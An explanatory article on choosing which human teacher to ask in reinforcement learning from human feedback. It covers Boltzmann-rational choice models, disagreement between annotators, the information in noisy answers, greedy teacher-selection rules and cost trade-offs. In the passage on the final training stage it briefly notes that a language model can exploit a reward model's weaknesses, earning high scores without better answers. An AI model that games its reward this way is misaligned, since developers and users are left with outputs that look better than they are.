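# Choosing which human teacher to ask, and when, in reinforcement learning from human feedback

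## Learning a reward from several human teachers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives each piece of behaviour a number, and the system learns by trial and error to earn high numbers. This works for games, where winning is easy to define, but it works badly for tasks where people can recognise a good result and can't write down what makes it good. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of walking. Machine learning experts know how to walk, but they still struggle to write a reward function that produces a two-legged gait. In RLHF, people pick the better of two samples of behaviour, and the system estimates a reward function from many such choices.

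A teacher is a person, or another source of judgements such as a medical test, that the system can ask for feedback. Large projects use many teachers, who differ in accuracy, expertise and price. In active teacher selection, the system decides at each step whether to ask for feedback and which teacher to ask.

### From comparisons to a trained system

Language models are the best-known use of RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, describes the usual pipeline in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good answers that people have written. They then collect comparisons between answers and use them to fit a reward model, which estimates how good any given answer is. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score well on the reward model. The second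 stage uses comparisons because most people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct example.

One of the survey's examples comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements of several language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change. The user preferred the longer answer. PRISM also collected scores from its users, but the survey presents the exchange as a bare choice, the form of feedback that RLHF typically uses. A choice does not show how much better the preferred answer is, so anyone who wants to get from choices to scores needs an assumption about how choices arise from the worth of the items. Nearly everyone in the field makes the same one:

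P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

Here Δ is the utility gap, the true utility of item i minus that of item j. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the teacher picks the better item. Statisticians call the formula with β fixed at 1 the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. In reward learning, a teacher who follows the formula is called "Boltzmann-rational".

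If answer A has utility 3 and answer B has utility 2, then Δ = 1. A teacher with β = 1 picks A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. A teacher with β = 3 picks A about 95% of the time, and one with β = 0 picks it half the time. If β stays at 1 but the gap widens to 3, the probability is also about 95%, because β and Δ enter the formula only as a product. An easier question can therefore raise a teacher's accuracy as much as a higher β.

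Adding the same number to every utility leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a system can learn only differences in utility from comparisons. Doubling every utility while halving β also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the system needs some idea of β to tell how large those differences are.

Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, concede that the formula is a simplification that misses much about human decisions. They attribute its success to one feature it gets right: people make more mistakes when the two items are close in value.

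To build the reward model, developers typically take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. For each recorded comparison, they compute the two answers' scores and substitute the difference for Δ in the formula, which gives the model's probability for the choice the teacher actually made. If an untrained model scores the Zuma answer one point above the Ramaphosa answer, that probability is only 27% (with β = 1). Training changes the model's weights to raise these probabilities over the whole dataset, a procedure called maximum likelihood.

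The last stage of the pipeline uses these scores as the reward, minus a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its fine-tuned starting point. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an estimate, and a language model trained hard to score well can exploit its weaknesses by producing answers that earn high scores without being any better. Errors in the teachers' comparisons can therefore directly affect how the finished system behaves.

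Research on teacher selection often uses a smaller version of the middle stage, in which the learner keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each possible set of utilities. In each round of Barnett and colleagues' procedure, the system draws two items, chooses a teacher, asks that teacher which item is better, and updates the belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. The rounds stop once the belief has narrowed enough. Standard RLHF has no step for choosing a teacher.

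### The single-teacher assumption

In standard practice, the formula uses the same β for every teacher. Developers gather feedback from a large, varied group of people, then fit the reward model as though it all came from one person with constant accuracy. Freedman and colleagues call this the single-teacher assumption.

Suppose a system considers it equally likely that A beats B by one unit of utility or that B beats A by one unit, and a teacher picks A. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is better should rise from 50% to 95% if the teacher has β = 3, rise to 73% if β = 1, and stay at 50% if β = 0. A system that assumes β = 1 for every teacher moves to 73% in all three cases. It therefore learns too little from the careful teacher (β = 3) and updates on the guesser's choice (β = 0), which carries no information.

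An average β generally does not describe the whole pool accurately. Freedman and colleagues cite a proof by Shirali and colleagues (2025) that no single Boltzmann teacher can represent a mixture of different ones. For example, suppose half of the teachers never err and the other half guess. The pool then picks the better item 75% of the time, however large the gap between the items. To match that rate, a single teacher would need a β of 1.1 at a gap of one and 0.55 at a gap of two. Whatever single value the developers choose, the fitted model will therefore misjudge how much better some items are than others.

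Disagreement is the usual evidence of how far real teachers depart from the assumption of a single teacher. Freedman and colleagues point to three influential studies, by Stiennon and colleagues (2020), Bai and colleagues (2022) and Ouyang and colleagues (2022), that assumed a single teacher although the annotators and researchers involved disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

Recent figures fall in or near the same range, even among highly qualified people. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 16 experts, each with at least a master's degree, compared 5,651 pairs of long research reports, with three experts judging each pair. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. The researchers had kept only the two best reports for each question, so the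 comparisons were harder than randomly chosen ones would have been. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, reports 71% agreement between experts who often spent more than an hour on a comparison, though OpenAI used those judgements to evaluate models, not to train a reward. Agreement can be higher. *TaP* (2025) reports a figure near 80% for 300 pairs of model answers, with ties allowed.

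These numbers are weaker evidence against the single-teacher assumption than they look. Two teachers with the same β also disagree, because each errs at random. If both pick the better item 83% of the time, they disagree on 2 × 0.83 × 0.17 of the pairs, or 28%, which is almost exactly what Lv and colleagues found. In an experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is tiny, but a person seems to disagree with their earlier self roughly as often as two experts disagree with each other. Participants were often inconsistent on pairs where they had first marked one answer "slightly better", as one would expect if small differences between answers make choices noisy. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports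 a related kind of inconsistency in a larger dataset, PRISM. The median annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they had rated.

A disagreement rate combines the noise in each person's answers, differences in reliability between people, and differences in what people want. Selecting teachers by reliability helps only with the differences in reliability, and a raw disagreement rate doesn't show how much of the disagreement they cause. The way projects recruit is better evidence that these differences exist. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) notes that Stiennon and colleagues trained people to judge summaries of either Reddit posts or CNN articles, which produced specialists, and that in another early study crowd workers often chose differently from the researchers who had hired them. Casual workers and specialists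 in the same pool are unlikely to share one β.

### Whom to ask and what to ask

Teacher selection means choosing whom to ask, while query selection means choosing which two items to show that person. Query selection has the longer history. Researchers have built systems that ask about the pair whose outcome the reward model is least sure of, or that spread their questions over the whole range of possible items. Barnett and colleagues, and later Freedman and colleagues, deliberately draw pairs at random instead, so that any gain must come from the choice of teacher.

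Two simple policies serve as baselines for selection rules. Uniform querying picks each teacher with equal probability. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) assumes this policy in its formal model of how RLHF data are generated. Fixed querying means always asking the same teacher, or asking on a schedule set in advance. These are separate constraints, because a system can ask at set times and still choose whom to ask each time. Much RLHF follows a fixed schedule in which developers collect a batch of comparisons, fit a reward model and then train against it.

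Companies' actual practices are harder to establish. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists annotator selection as a design decision in any RLHF project, including how many people to use, what qualifications to require, whether to draw them at random and whether to remove those whose answers look odd. Its survey of technical reports found that practices varied widely and that the reasons for them were often partial or missing.

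### Teachers and bandits

The multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, is a standard problem in statistics about choosing repeatedly among options of unknown quality. A player pulls one of several arms at each step, and each arm pays a random amount that varies around its own average, which the player does not know at the start. The aim is to get the largest total over all the pulls. A good strategy has to mix pulling the arm that has paid best so far, called exploiting, with testing the others, called exploring, because a player who settles too early may miss a better arm and one who keeps testing them all wastes pulls on bad ones.

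Bandit problems arise here in two ways. In the simpler one, the teachers are the arms. The system picks one teacher at each step, and the payoff is how much its belief improves. The setting of Barnett and colleagues fits this description but differs from the standard bandit problem in two respects. First, the system cannot observe the payoff, because it never sees the true utilities and so cannot check its belief against them. It has to calculate in advance how much an answer is likely to help. Second, the payoff changes as the system learns, so a teacher who is useful when the system knows nothing may be nearly useless once the rough order of the items is clear.

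In the other version, the system can either pull an arm or ask a teacher at each step. Each arm is an action in the world, and pulling it yields an item whose utility the system receives but cannot see. Freedman and colleagues call this a hidden utility bandit. In their main example, a program recommends conferences to a doctoral student and can consult professors about which kinds of paper are relevant. With three conferences and three professors, it has six possible moves each day, and the student gets no paper on days when it consults a professor. If the program only recommended conferences, it would learn what kinds of paper each one offers but not what those papers are worth to the student. The question of whether to ask at all comes up only in this version, because in the simpler one asking is all the system can do.

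### The line of work

Few papers study how to choose the teacher in RLHF. Statisticians had long estimated the skill of people who label data, in order to weigh their answers after collecting them, but Daniels-Koch and Freedman knew of no earlier work on choosing the teacher in RLHF when they named the "expertise problem" in 2022. Their simulated teachers are reliable on some questions and poor on others. In early 2023, Barnett and colleagues gave each teacher a single known β and asked whose answer would improve the belief most. Later that year, Freedman and colleagues released a preprint on the hidden utility bandit, which adds prices for the teachers and the option of not asking. They call their planning method for it Active Teacher Selection (ATS), and published the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in May 2026. All three papers came out of the Center for Human-Compatible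 AI at Berkeley, and Rachel Freedman is an author of each. Liu, Shi and Sun, statisticians elsewhere, choose the comparison and the teacher together in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024, since revised), and let β depend on the subject of the question. Their table of closely related work lists only the three Berkeley papers as earlier studies of teacher selection.

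## How much an answer reveals, and picking the teacher by it

A teacher who never errs picks the better item whether it is better by a little or by a lot, so a system can learn from that teacher which of two items is worth more, but not how much more. A less reliable teacher sometimes picks the worse item and, under the Boltzmann formula, does so more often when the gap in value is small. The frequency of mistakes is therefore evidence about the size of the gap. Barnett and colleagues built a selection rule on this observation and concluded that the most accurate teacher is often not the best one to ask. Whether this holds in a given case depends mainly on whether the system needs the sizes of the gaps or only the order of the items.

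### The information in one answer

Fisher information measures how precisely observations can determine an unknown number. It is high when a small change in the number would noticeably change the probabilities of the observations. Here the unknown number is the utility gap Δ, and each observation is one answer from a teacher whose β the system knows.

Let p be the probability that the teacher picks the better item, so that p = 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)). If the gap widens slightly, the logarithm of p rises at the rate β(1 − p), while the logarithm of 1 − p, the probability of a mistake, falls at the rate βp. The Fisher information is the average of the squares of these rates, with each answer weighted by its probability:

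I = p × β²(1 − p)² + (1 − p) × β²p² = β²p(1 − p)

Raising β increases β², which reflects how much more sharply a more reliable teacher's choices respond to the gap. It also reduces p(1 − p), because a teacher who is nearly always right gives nearly the same answers at every gap. This reduction eventually outweighs the growth in β² because it is exponential. For a fixed gap, the information peaks when βΔ is about 2.4, where the teacher is right about 92% of the time.

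The table gives the values for a gap of 1. After n independent answers, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 1/√(nI). The last column shows how many answers are needed to reduce the error to half the gap, based on this approximation.

| β | Chance of picking the better item | Information about the gap | Answers for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 | 68 |
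| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 | 10 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 | 9 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 | 14 |
| 50 | almost 100% | about 0 | no practical number |

A teacher with β = 50 would pick the worse item about once in 5 × 10²¹ comparisons, so no one could collect enough mistakes to estimate the gap.

The best β is about 2.4/Δ, so no level of reliability is best for every question. A teacher with β = 24 is ideal for measuring a gap of 0.1 and useless for measuring a gap of 1. A system that can choose its questions can show a reliable teacher two items that are closer in value instead of looking for a noisier teacher. In their survey, Liu and colleagues use the same formula with β = 1 to compare questions, and find that the informative pairs have very different features but an outcome that is not nearly certain. Relative to the size of the gap, the information from any teacher with a positive β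 has the same maximum, 0.44, but the gap at which it occurs depends on β. Noise therefore has no value in itself, but it helps when the system can't choose the pairs and most of the gaps it meets are much larger than 2.4/β for the reliable teachers.

### Order and size

If only the order of two items matters, the peak disappears and a higher β is always better. In the earlier example, the system gives equal odds to A beating B by one unit and B beating A by one unit. An answer from a teacher with β = 1 then carries an average of 0.16 bits of information about the order, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. The average rises to 0.47 bits with β = 2, 0.87 with β = 4, and one full bit with a perfect teacher. A higher β is always better because randomly flipping some of a more reliable teacher's answers can imitate a less reliable teacher, and random flips can't add information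 about the order.

A perfect teacher's answer reveals less when the system already has a good idea of the order. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) points out that an error-free answer carries at most one bit of information, and reaches that limit only when the system considers both items equally likely to be better. If the system is 95% sure that one item is better, the expected information falls to 0.29 bits. Because of the one-bit limit, sorting ten items takes at least 22 answers when every order is equally likely, even with a perfect teacher.

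"Always better" applies to the two items being compared. Suppose the system can compare A and C only with a third item, B, and both are better than B. A perfect teacher's answers then don't reveal whether A or C is better, but a teacher who makes mistakes would, over many answers, show which of them beats B by more. A system can therefore need to know how much better one item is than another, even when its final goal is a ranking.

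Some uses of a reward model depend only on how it ranks answers. For example, a program that generates ten answers and shows the user the highest-scoring one makes the same choice whatever the margin. In the final stage of RLHF, the size of the margin also matters, because training balances the reward against a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the theoretical optimum given in the survey by Liu and colleagues, the trained model multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/τ), where r is the answer's reward and τ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose two answers were equally likely at the start and τ = 1. If the better one leads by one unit of reward, the trained model gives it 73% of the time, and if it leads by three units, 95%. With τ = 0.1, the model gives the better answer more than 99.9% of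 the time in both cases, so the size of the lead matters less when the penalty is weak.

The sizes of the rewards also matter when an action's result is uncertain. In Freedman and colleagues' conference example, application papers are worth 8 to the student, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. ICLR papers are 80% application and 20% theory, for an average of 6.6. ICML papers are 20% application and 80% benchmark, for an average of 5.6. If benchmark papers were worth 7, the three kinds would still be in the same order, but ICML would average 7.2 and be the better recommendation.

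Sometimes, though, the order and a sensible starting belief are enough. A system given only the order of the three kinds, and that started with every value from 0 to 10 equally likely, would estimate their values as 7.5, 5 and 2.5 and correctly choose ICLR.

The professors in the same example show that a "more informative" answer can have no practical advantage. One professor guesses, one has β = 0.01 and one has β = 50. On the gap of 3 between application and benchmark papers, the professor with β = 50 makes no mistakes in practice and reveals nothing about the size of the gap. The professor with β = 0.01 picks the better paper 50.75% of the time. These answers are technically more informative about the size, but the system would need about 40,000 of them to estimate the gap with a standard error of 1.

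A robot that moves to a new setting may also need to know how large a reward is, even if it could ignore the size before. The proof in *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reduces to a bet. Suppose a person always chooses an action worth θ over an action worth nothing. The robot learns only that θ is positive. Later, it has to decide whether to take a gamble that yields θ with probability 2/5 and loses 1 otherwise. It should accept only if θ is above 1.5, but the person's perfect choices do not show whether it is.

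### One update, worked through

Suppose A is known to be better than B, and the gap is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The system asks a perfect teacher, who picks A. The teacher would always pick A in either case, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds at one to one. Repeating the question to the same teacher would not change the odds either.

A teacher with β = 0.5 picks A 62% of the time if the gap is 1 and 82% of the time if it is 3. If this teacher picks A, the probability that the gap is 3 rises from 50% to 0.82/(0.82 + 0.62), or 57%. If the teacher picks B, the probability falls to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.38), or 33%. The mistake changes the belief more than the correct answer does because it is rarer and its probability depends more strongly on the gap.

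On average, the answer carries only 0.035 bits of information about whether the gap is 1 or 3. Even the ideal teacher for this question, with a β of about 1.25, would provide less than 0.08 bits, whereas a perfect teacher can provide a full bit about which option is better when that is still open. If 20 teachers with β = 0.5 answered independently and 16 of them picked A, the system would assign an 81% probability to the gap being 3. Learning the size of a gap from teachers' mistakes is slow, and it makes sense mainly once the order of the options, which takes fewer answers to learn, is nearly settled.

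### Which mistakes carry information

The update works only because the chance of a mistake depends on the gap. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics paper, tests how well its method copes with bad feedback from two kinds of simulated teacher. "Stochastic" teachers follow the Boltzmann formula, while "mistaken" teachers reverse a fixed share of their answers, 10% or 15%, on easy and hard questions alike. No reward function can explain the reversed answers on easy questions.

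If a teacher errs 10% of the time regardless of the gap, answer A is equally likely at a gap of 1 and a gap of 3, so the belief stays at 50%, as it does with a perfect teacher. A system that mistook this teacher for a Boltzmann-rational one would do worse, because a 10% error rate corresponds to a βΔ of 2.2 under the formula and the system would tend to infer that same gap for every pair. Real people presumably hesitate over close calls and also misread questions or click the wrong button, but only the hesitation is evidence about the size of the gap.

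Before the work on teacher selection began, Chan and colleagues had made a more general case for learning from irrational behaviour. They studied systems that learn by watching people act, not from comparisons. One of their proofs uses the same choice between an action worth θ and an action worth nothing. A Boltzmann-rational person takes the action worth θ with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βθ)). This probability is different for every value of θ, so an observer who knew it exactly could calculate θ. Noisy behaviour can therefore reveal θ completely in principle, but the observer would need unlimited data to learn the person's whole policy exactly. A single answer may reveal little about θ, as the update above shows.

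They also simulated short records of behaviour. In 20 small random decision problems, a simulated person acted for up to 30 steps under one of several biases. An observer with a correct model of the bias tried to identify the person's reward function among 64 candidates. Every type of bias except one, a model of loss aversion, had at least one setting at which the observer learned more from the biased person than from a rational one.

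In a driving simulation, an observer had to learn which of four weights a driver placed on keeping up speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whichever weight it had, so the observer gained almost none of the information needed to identify the weight. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake if it gave speed enough weight, and the observer gained about half of that information. The short-sighted driver's choices contained no random noise, so the benefit came from behaviour that changed with the driver's preferences.

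All of this depends on a correct model of the person. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat a systematically biased person as Boltzmann-rational, the results could be worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour. Knowing the type of bias was often enough to do better than the Boltzmann assumption, even when the observer had the strength of the bias wrong, but they note that benefiting from irrationality requires a precise model.

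Which kind of feedback is more informative also depends on how reliable the person is. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) simulated people who could either demonstrate a task or compare two attempts at it, with the same β for both. Demonstrations were more informative when β was high, and comparisons when it was low. They explain that an unreliable person choosing among all possible behaviours will often land on one that reveals little, while a well-chosen comparison removes those options in advance. They also prove that when a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the system's assumed β rises. A system that overestimates a teacher's reliability can therefore take a mistake it could have learned from as strong evidence for the wrong reward function.

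### Asking the teacher whose next answer should help most

Barnett and colleagues turn these ideas into a procedure. They describe each item by a list of features, such as a restaurant's cleanliness or the spiciness of its food, and treat utility as a weighted sum of the features. The system has to learn the weights. Once it has drawn a pair of items, it chooses the teacher in three steps:

1. For each teacher, it uses its current belief and the teacher's β to calculate how likely the teacher is to pick each item.
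2. For each of the two possible answers, it calculates the belief it would hold afterwards and scores the error of that belief. It then averages the two scores, weighted by the probabilities of the answers.
3. It asks the teacher with the lowest average score.

The rounds end when the entropy of the belief, a measure of how spread out the belief is, falls below a threshold.

Barnett and colleagues use two measures of error. Mean squared error is the average squared distance between the true weights and the weights in the belief. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the belief gives to the true weights, so it is low when that probability is high. Since the true weights are hidden, the system averages each measure over the possible sets of weights, treating each set as the truth with the probability it currently gives that set. The expected squared error is then twice the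 variance that the system expects to remain in its belief, and the expected log loss is the entropy that it expects to remain. Choosing a teacher by log loss therefore means choosing the one with the largest expected gain in information, which is the criterion Ghosal and colleagues use to choose between kinds of feedback.

The table illustrates the rule with a single unknown gap and three teachers. It lists the expected squared error after one answer. Before any answer, this error is 2.00 for both beliefs.

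| Teacher | The gap is 1 or 3 | The gap is 1 or −1 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 1.91 | 1.88 |
| β = 1 | 1.82 | 1.57 |
| Never errs | 2.00 | 0.00 |

When the system knows the order but not the size, the rule selects the teacher with β = 1. When the system doesn't know the order, the rule selects the perfect teacher, because a single answer from that teacher reveals it.

Earlier work on query selection used volume removal as its criterion. After each answer, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of every hypothesis by the probability of that answer under the hypothesis, so the total falls below one. Volume removal selects the question expected to reduce the total most. Barnett and colleagues reject it for choosing teachers because a higher β can remove more volume without making the belief more accurate. Whether a higher β does remove more depends on how one calculates the volume, but the amount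 removed is a poor guide to which teacher to ask either way. Under the choice formula itself, a teacher who guesses halves the probability of every hypothesis and so removes half the total, though the answer is worthless.

The researchers then mapped the best β for a range of beliefs about a single gap, each a normal distribution with its own mean and width. A high β was best when the mean was zero, because either order was then equally likely. A wide distribution also favoured a high β, because a reliable answer could rule out much of it at once. A lower β was best when the distribution was narrow and its mean was away from zero, and the best value was about 1 across a large region of the map.

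The information formula explains the narrow case, where the system's belief about the gap is concentrated near some value m. The best β is then about 2.4/m, or 1.2 for a gap near 2. The formula doesn't work for a wide belief, because it measures how well an answer separates the true gap from values very near it. It gives a perfect teacher a value of zero at every gap except an exact tie, even when the system's belief favors neither item. The expected error works in both cases, so it is the better criterion early in learning.

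Liu and colleagues propose a method that uses Fisher information to choose the pair and the teacher together. It combines the information from all the answers so far in a matrix and chooses the next question to make the matrix's determinant as large as possible, which shrinks the region of weights that remain plausible. For any given pair, this ranks the teachers exactly by β²p(1 − p), with p calculated from the current estimate of the weights. The method therefore needs a starting set of answers before it can select anything, and a poor early estimate can lead it to choose the wrong teacher.

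Their first theorem states that the teacher with the highest β is not necessarily the most informative. In the table for a gap of 1, for example, a teacher with β = 2 is more informative than one with β = 4. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that lawyers should not be the only people to judge answers about law, because teachers from other fields can add valuable insights. The theorem does not support that reason, since its noisier teachers have the same utility function as the lawyers and only make more mistakes. It would favour asking them only if the lawyers hardly ever erred on typical pairs and the developers needed to know the sizes of the utility gaps.

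Barnett and colleagues' rule is greedy, meaning it doesn't plan for later questions. Freedman and colleagues describe it as a one-step version of their own planning method.

### Why the belief converges

Barnett and colleagues prove that the belief converges to the true weights as the number of random questions grows without limit, provided each teacher's β is positive and finite and the system initially gives the true weights some probability. Their proof compares the true weights with any rival set. On average, each answer shifts the odds towards the true weights by an amount that depends on how much the two sets' predictions of the teacher's choice differ. These shifts add up, so the rival's probability goes to zero.

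If β = 0, both sets of weights predict a 50% chance for either answer, so the answer doesn't change the odds between them. If β is infinite, both sets predict the same answer whenever they agree on which item is better. A system with perfect teachers could therefore never distinguish the true weights from those weights doubled, because doubling leaves every ranking unchanged.

Even with a positive, finite β, the shifts can be small. Suppose the gap in the worked example really is 3 and the system asks teachers with β = 0.5. Each answer then multiplies the odds in favour of 3 over 1 by about 1.09 in a typical run, so reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about 50 answers. The theorem also holds when the system picks teachers at random, so it gives no reason to prefer greedy selection. Any advantage of greedy selection must come from reducing the error faster.

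### The restaurant simulation

Barnett and colleagues measured this in a simulation of restaurant recommendation. Each restaurant had cleanliness and spiciness scores from 1 to 10, and a 0 or 1 for whether it suited vegans. The system had to learn three weights, each between −10 and 10, and initially treated every combination as equally likely. It could choose among 21 teachers, whose β values were evenly spaced from 0 to 4. In each run, it asked 100 questions about random pairs of restaurants. The researchers did 100 runs, each with new true weights, and used the same pairs for every selection method within a run.

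The paper compares greedy selection, by squared error and by log loss, with three simpler policies: always asking the teacher with the highest β, picking a teacher at random, and always asking the teacher with β = 1. Both greedy versions had lower error than all three, and each did best on the measure it used to select teachers. The paper shows these results as curves, with shading for the spread between runs, and does not quantify the improvement.

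The preferred β fell as learning went on. At the start, the system mostly asked reliable teachers, whose answers showed which restaurant was better. Later, when it could usually predict that, it turned to less reliable teachers to learn how much better the restaurant was.

The scale of the problem favours this pattern. Given the range of the weights and features, the gap between two random restaurants is typically about 30 units. At that gap, even the teacher with β = 0.2, the least reliable apart from the guesser, picks the better restaurant 99.8% of the time. The ideal β for measuring a gap of 30 would be 0.08, lower than that of any teacher except the guesser. The teacher with β = 4 hardly ever errs unless the gap is below 1. Nearly all the teachers are therefore close to perfect on a typical question, and asking a noisy one loses almost no accuracy about the order. If typical gaps were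 around 1 instead, the same teachers would range from guessing to 98% accuracy, and the noisiest would reveal little about either the order or the size of the gap.

Both error measures also penalise errors in the overall length of the weight vector. A very reliable teacher can reveal the ratios between the weights by judging many different trade-offs, such as a cleaner restaurant against a spicier one, but not the overall length, which mistakes help to measure. However, doubling all the weights would leave a recommender's ranking of restaurants unchanged. The simulation shows that greedy selection gives better estimates of the weights, but it did not measure whether the user would get better recommendations.

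The only baseline that sticks to a moderately noisy teacher always asks the one with β = 1, and even that teacher is nearly perfect on a typical pair of restaurants. A policy that always asked the teacher with β = 0.2, or that switched from a reliable teacher to a noisy one after a set number of questions, might have done nearly as well as the greedy rule. Without these comparisons, one can't tell how much of the improvement came from adapting to the belief and how much from asking noisier teachers more often.

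Barnett and colleagues assume that each teacher has a single known β and that all the teachers want the same thing from a restaurant. An error in β would matter most for the estimated sizes of the reward gaps, because a system that sets a teacher's β at twice its true value will estimate gaps half as large as the true ones. Questions are also free in the simulation, so asking a careful expert costs the same as asking a careless passer-by.

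## Weighing a teacher's price against the answer

Barnett and colleagues' rule selects the teacher whose answer should improve the belief most, whatever that teacher charges. The rule in Liu and colleagues' survey, which chooses pairs and teachers together, has no price term either. Both rules would select a specialist over a student for a slightly more informative answer at a hundred times the price. *Cost-Effective Active Learning from Diverse Labelers* similarly criticises earlier data-labelling methods that chose labellers by expertise but assumed they all charged the same. The simplest remedy is to divide the information expected from each teacher's answer by its price and ask the teacher with the highest result.

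### A worker and an expert

Suppose a crowd worker has β = 0.5 and charges $1 per answer, and an expert has β = 2. The information an answer gives about the size of the gap between two items is β²p(1 − p). When the gap is close to zero, both teachers pick the better item about half the time, so p(1 − p) is the same for both and the expert's answer carries 16 times as much information as the worker's. At a gap of 1, the ratio falls to about 7. At a gap of 3, the expert almost never makes a mistake, so the expert's answer carries only about a quarter as much information as the worker's.

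Each ratio is also a break-even price. At a gap of 1, the expert is the better buy below about $7, and at a gap of 3, only below 26 cents. The table also lists break-even prices for a system that needs to know which item is better and starts with equal odds that either one is better by the stated gap. All these figures are calculations from the choice formula, not experimental results.

| Gap | Worker picks the better item | Expert picks the better item | Break-even price of the expert, to learn the size | Break-even price of the expert, to learn the order |
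|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 50% | 50% | $16 | $16 |
| 1 | 62% | 88% | $7.10 | $10.80 |
| 2 | 73% | 98% | $1.40 | $5.40 |
| 3 | 82% | 99.8% | $0.26 | $3.10 |

The system should ask the expert when the ratio of the expert's price to the worker's is less than the ratio of the information their answers provide. If the expert charges $5 and the goal is to estimate the sizes of gaps, the system should send the expert pairs with gaps below about 1.2 and send the rest to workers. If the order is unknown, the expert is worth $5 up to a gap of about 2.1. The system can't observe the gap, so it has to average the information over its current belief about the gap. Experts are therefore likely to be worth their fees early on, when the order of most pairs is still uncertain, and later for pairs that appear close.

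The price should include every cost of getting an answer. If the expert charges $10 and the worker charges $1, the worker is the better buy at a gap of 1, because the price ratio of 10 is above the break-even ratio of 7.1. If each answer also costs $1 in administration, the totals are $11 and $2, the ratio drops to 5.5, and the expert becomes the better buy. In a hidden utility bandit, the price also includes the value of the action the system gives up to ask.

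### One expert answer or several cheap ones

Yan, Rosales and colleagues (2011), in *Active Learning from Crowds*, note that several non-experts can often be cheaper than one expert. How many non-experts it takes to replace the expert depends on what the project does with their answers.

If the workers answer independently, their information about the size of a gap adds up. On a pair with a gap of 1, about seven workers' answers are as informative as one answer from the expert. Replacing the expert takes many more workers if the project keeps only the majority's choice. By majority vote, three workers pick the better item 68% of the time and eleven do so 80% of the time, and it takes 23 to beat the expert's 88%. A majority vote loses information because it treats a 12 to 11 split the same as a unanimous result, although the split is weak evidence. An expert who charged $15 would fail the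 test in the last column of the table but still cost less than the 23-worker vote.

The project could also spend the same money on answers about different pairs. Suppose again that the system gives equal odds to either item being better by 1. Five worker answers about one pair provide an average of 0.20 bits about its order, while one answer about each of five unrelated pairs provides a total of 0.22 bits. Repetition loses little here because a single answer from such a noisy teacher barely reduces the uncertainty about a pair. It loses much more with the expert, whose five answers provide about 2.4 bits when spread over five pairs but at most one bit about the order of a single pair.

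Asking about different pairs has another advantage when utility is a weighted sum of features, as in the restaurant simulation. An answer provides information only about the combination of features in which the two items differ. If two restaurants differ only in cleanliness, no number of answers about them will reveal the value of spiciness. At a gap of 1, fourteen worker answers carry about as much total information as two expert answers. But with ten features, two expert answers can cover only two combinations, while fourteen worker answers on varied pairs can provide a little information about all ten features.

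Collecting several answers about the same pair makes more sense when pairs are expensive to produce. If a pair costs $1 to produce and a worker's answer costs 10 cents, five answers about one pair cost $1.50, while one answer about each of five pairs costs $5.50 and provides only slightly more information. Repetition also makes sense when a project needs a reliable answer about a particular pair, for example to test a reward model.

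All of this assumes that the workers make their mistakes independently. If an answer contains a plausible medical error, most workers without medical training may miss it, and a larger vote will only make the wrong result look more certain. A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough estimate of the effect. If any two workers' answers to the same pair have correlation ρ once the true gap is fixed, n answers are worth about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, twenty answers are worth about seven. The total never exceeds 1/ρ, so with ρ = 0.2 no number of workers can provide more than five independent answers' worth of information. They could not match the expert at a gap of 1, where a single expert answer is worth seven independent worker answers.

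If the shared mistakes vary from pair to pair, asking about more pairs still helps, because the mistakes partly cancel out when the system fits the reward model. But if every worker prefers longer answers regardless of quality, the mistakes don't cancel out, and the reward model learns to favour length. Only a teacher without that bias can correct the model.

### Earlier rules for imperfect labellers

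Research on active learning, in which a system chooses which examples people should label, dealt with prices before RLHF did. Its usual task is classification, such as deciding whether an email is spam. In *Proactive learning* (2008), Donmez and Carbonell dropped the usual assumption of a single labeller who is always available, correct and charges the same price. They chose the example and the labeller together within a budget, and reported that this usually beat relying on a single imperfect labeller.

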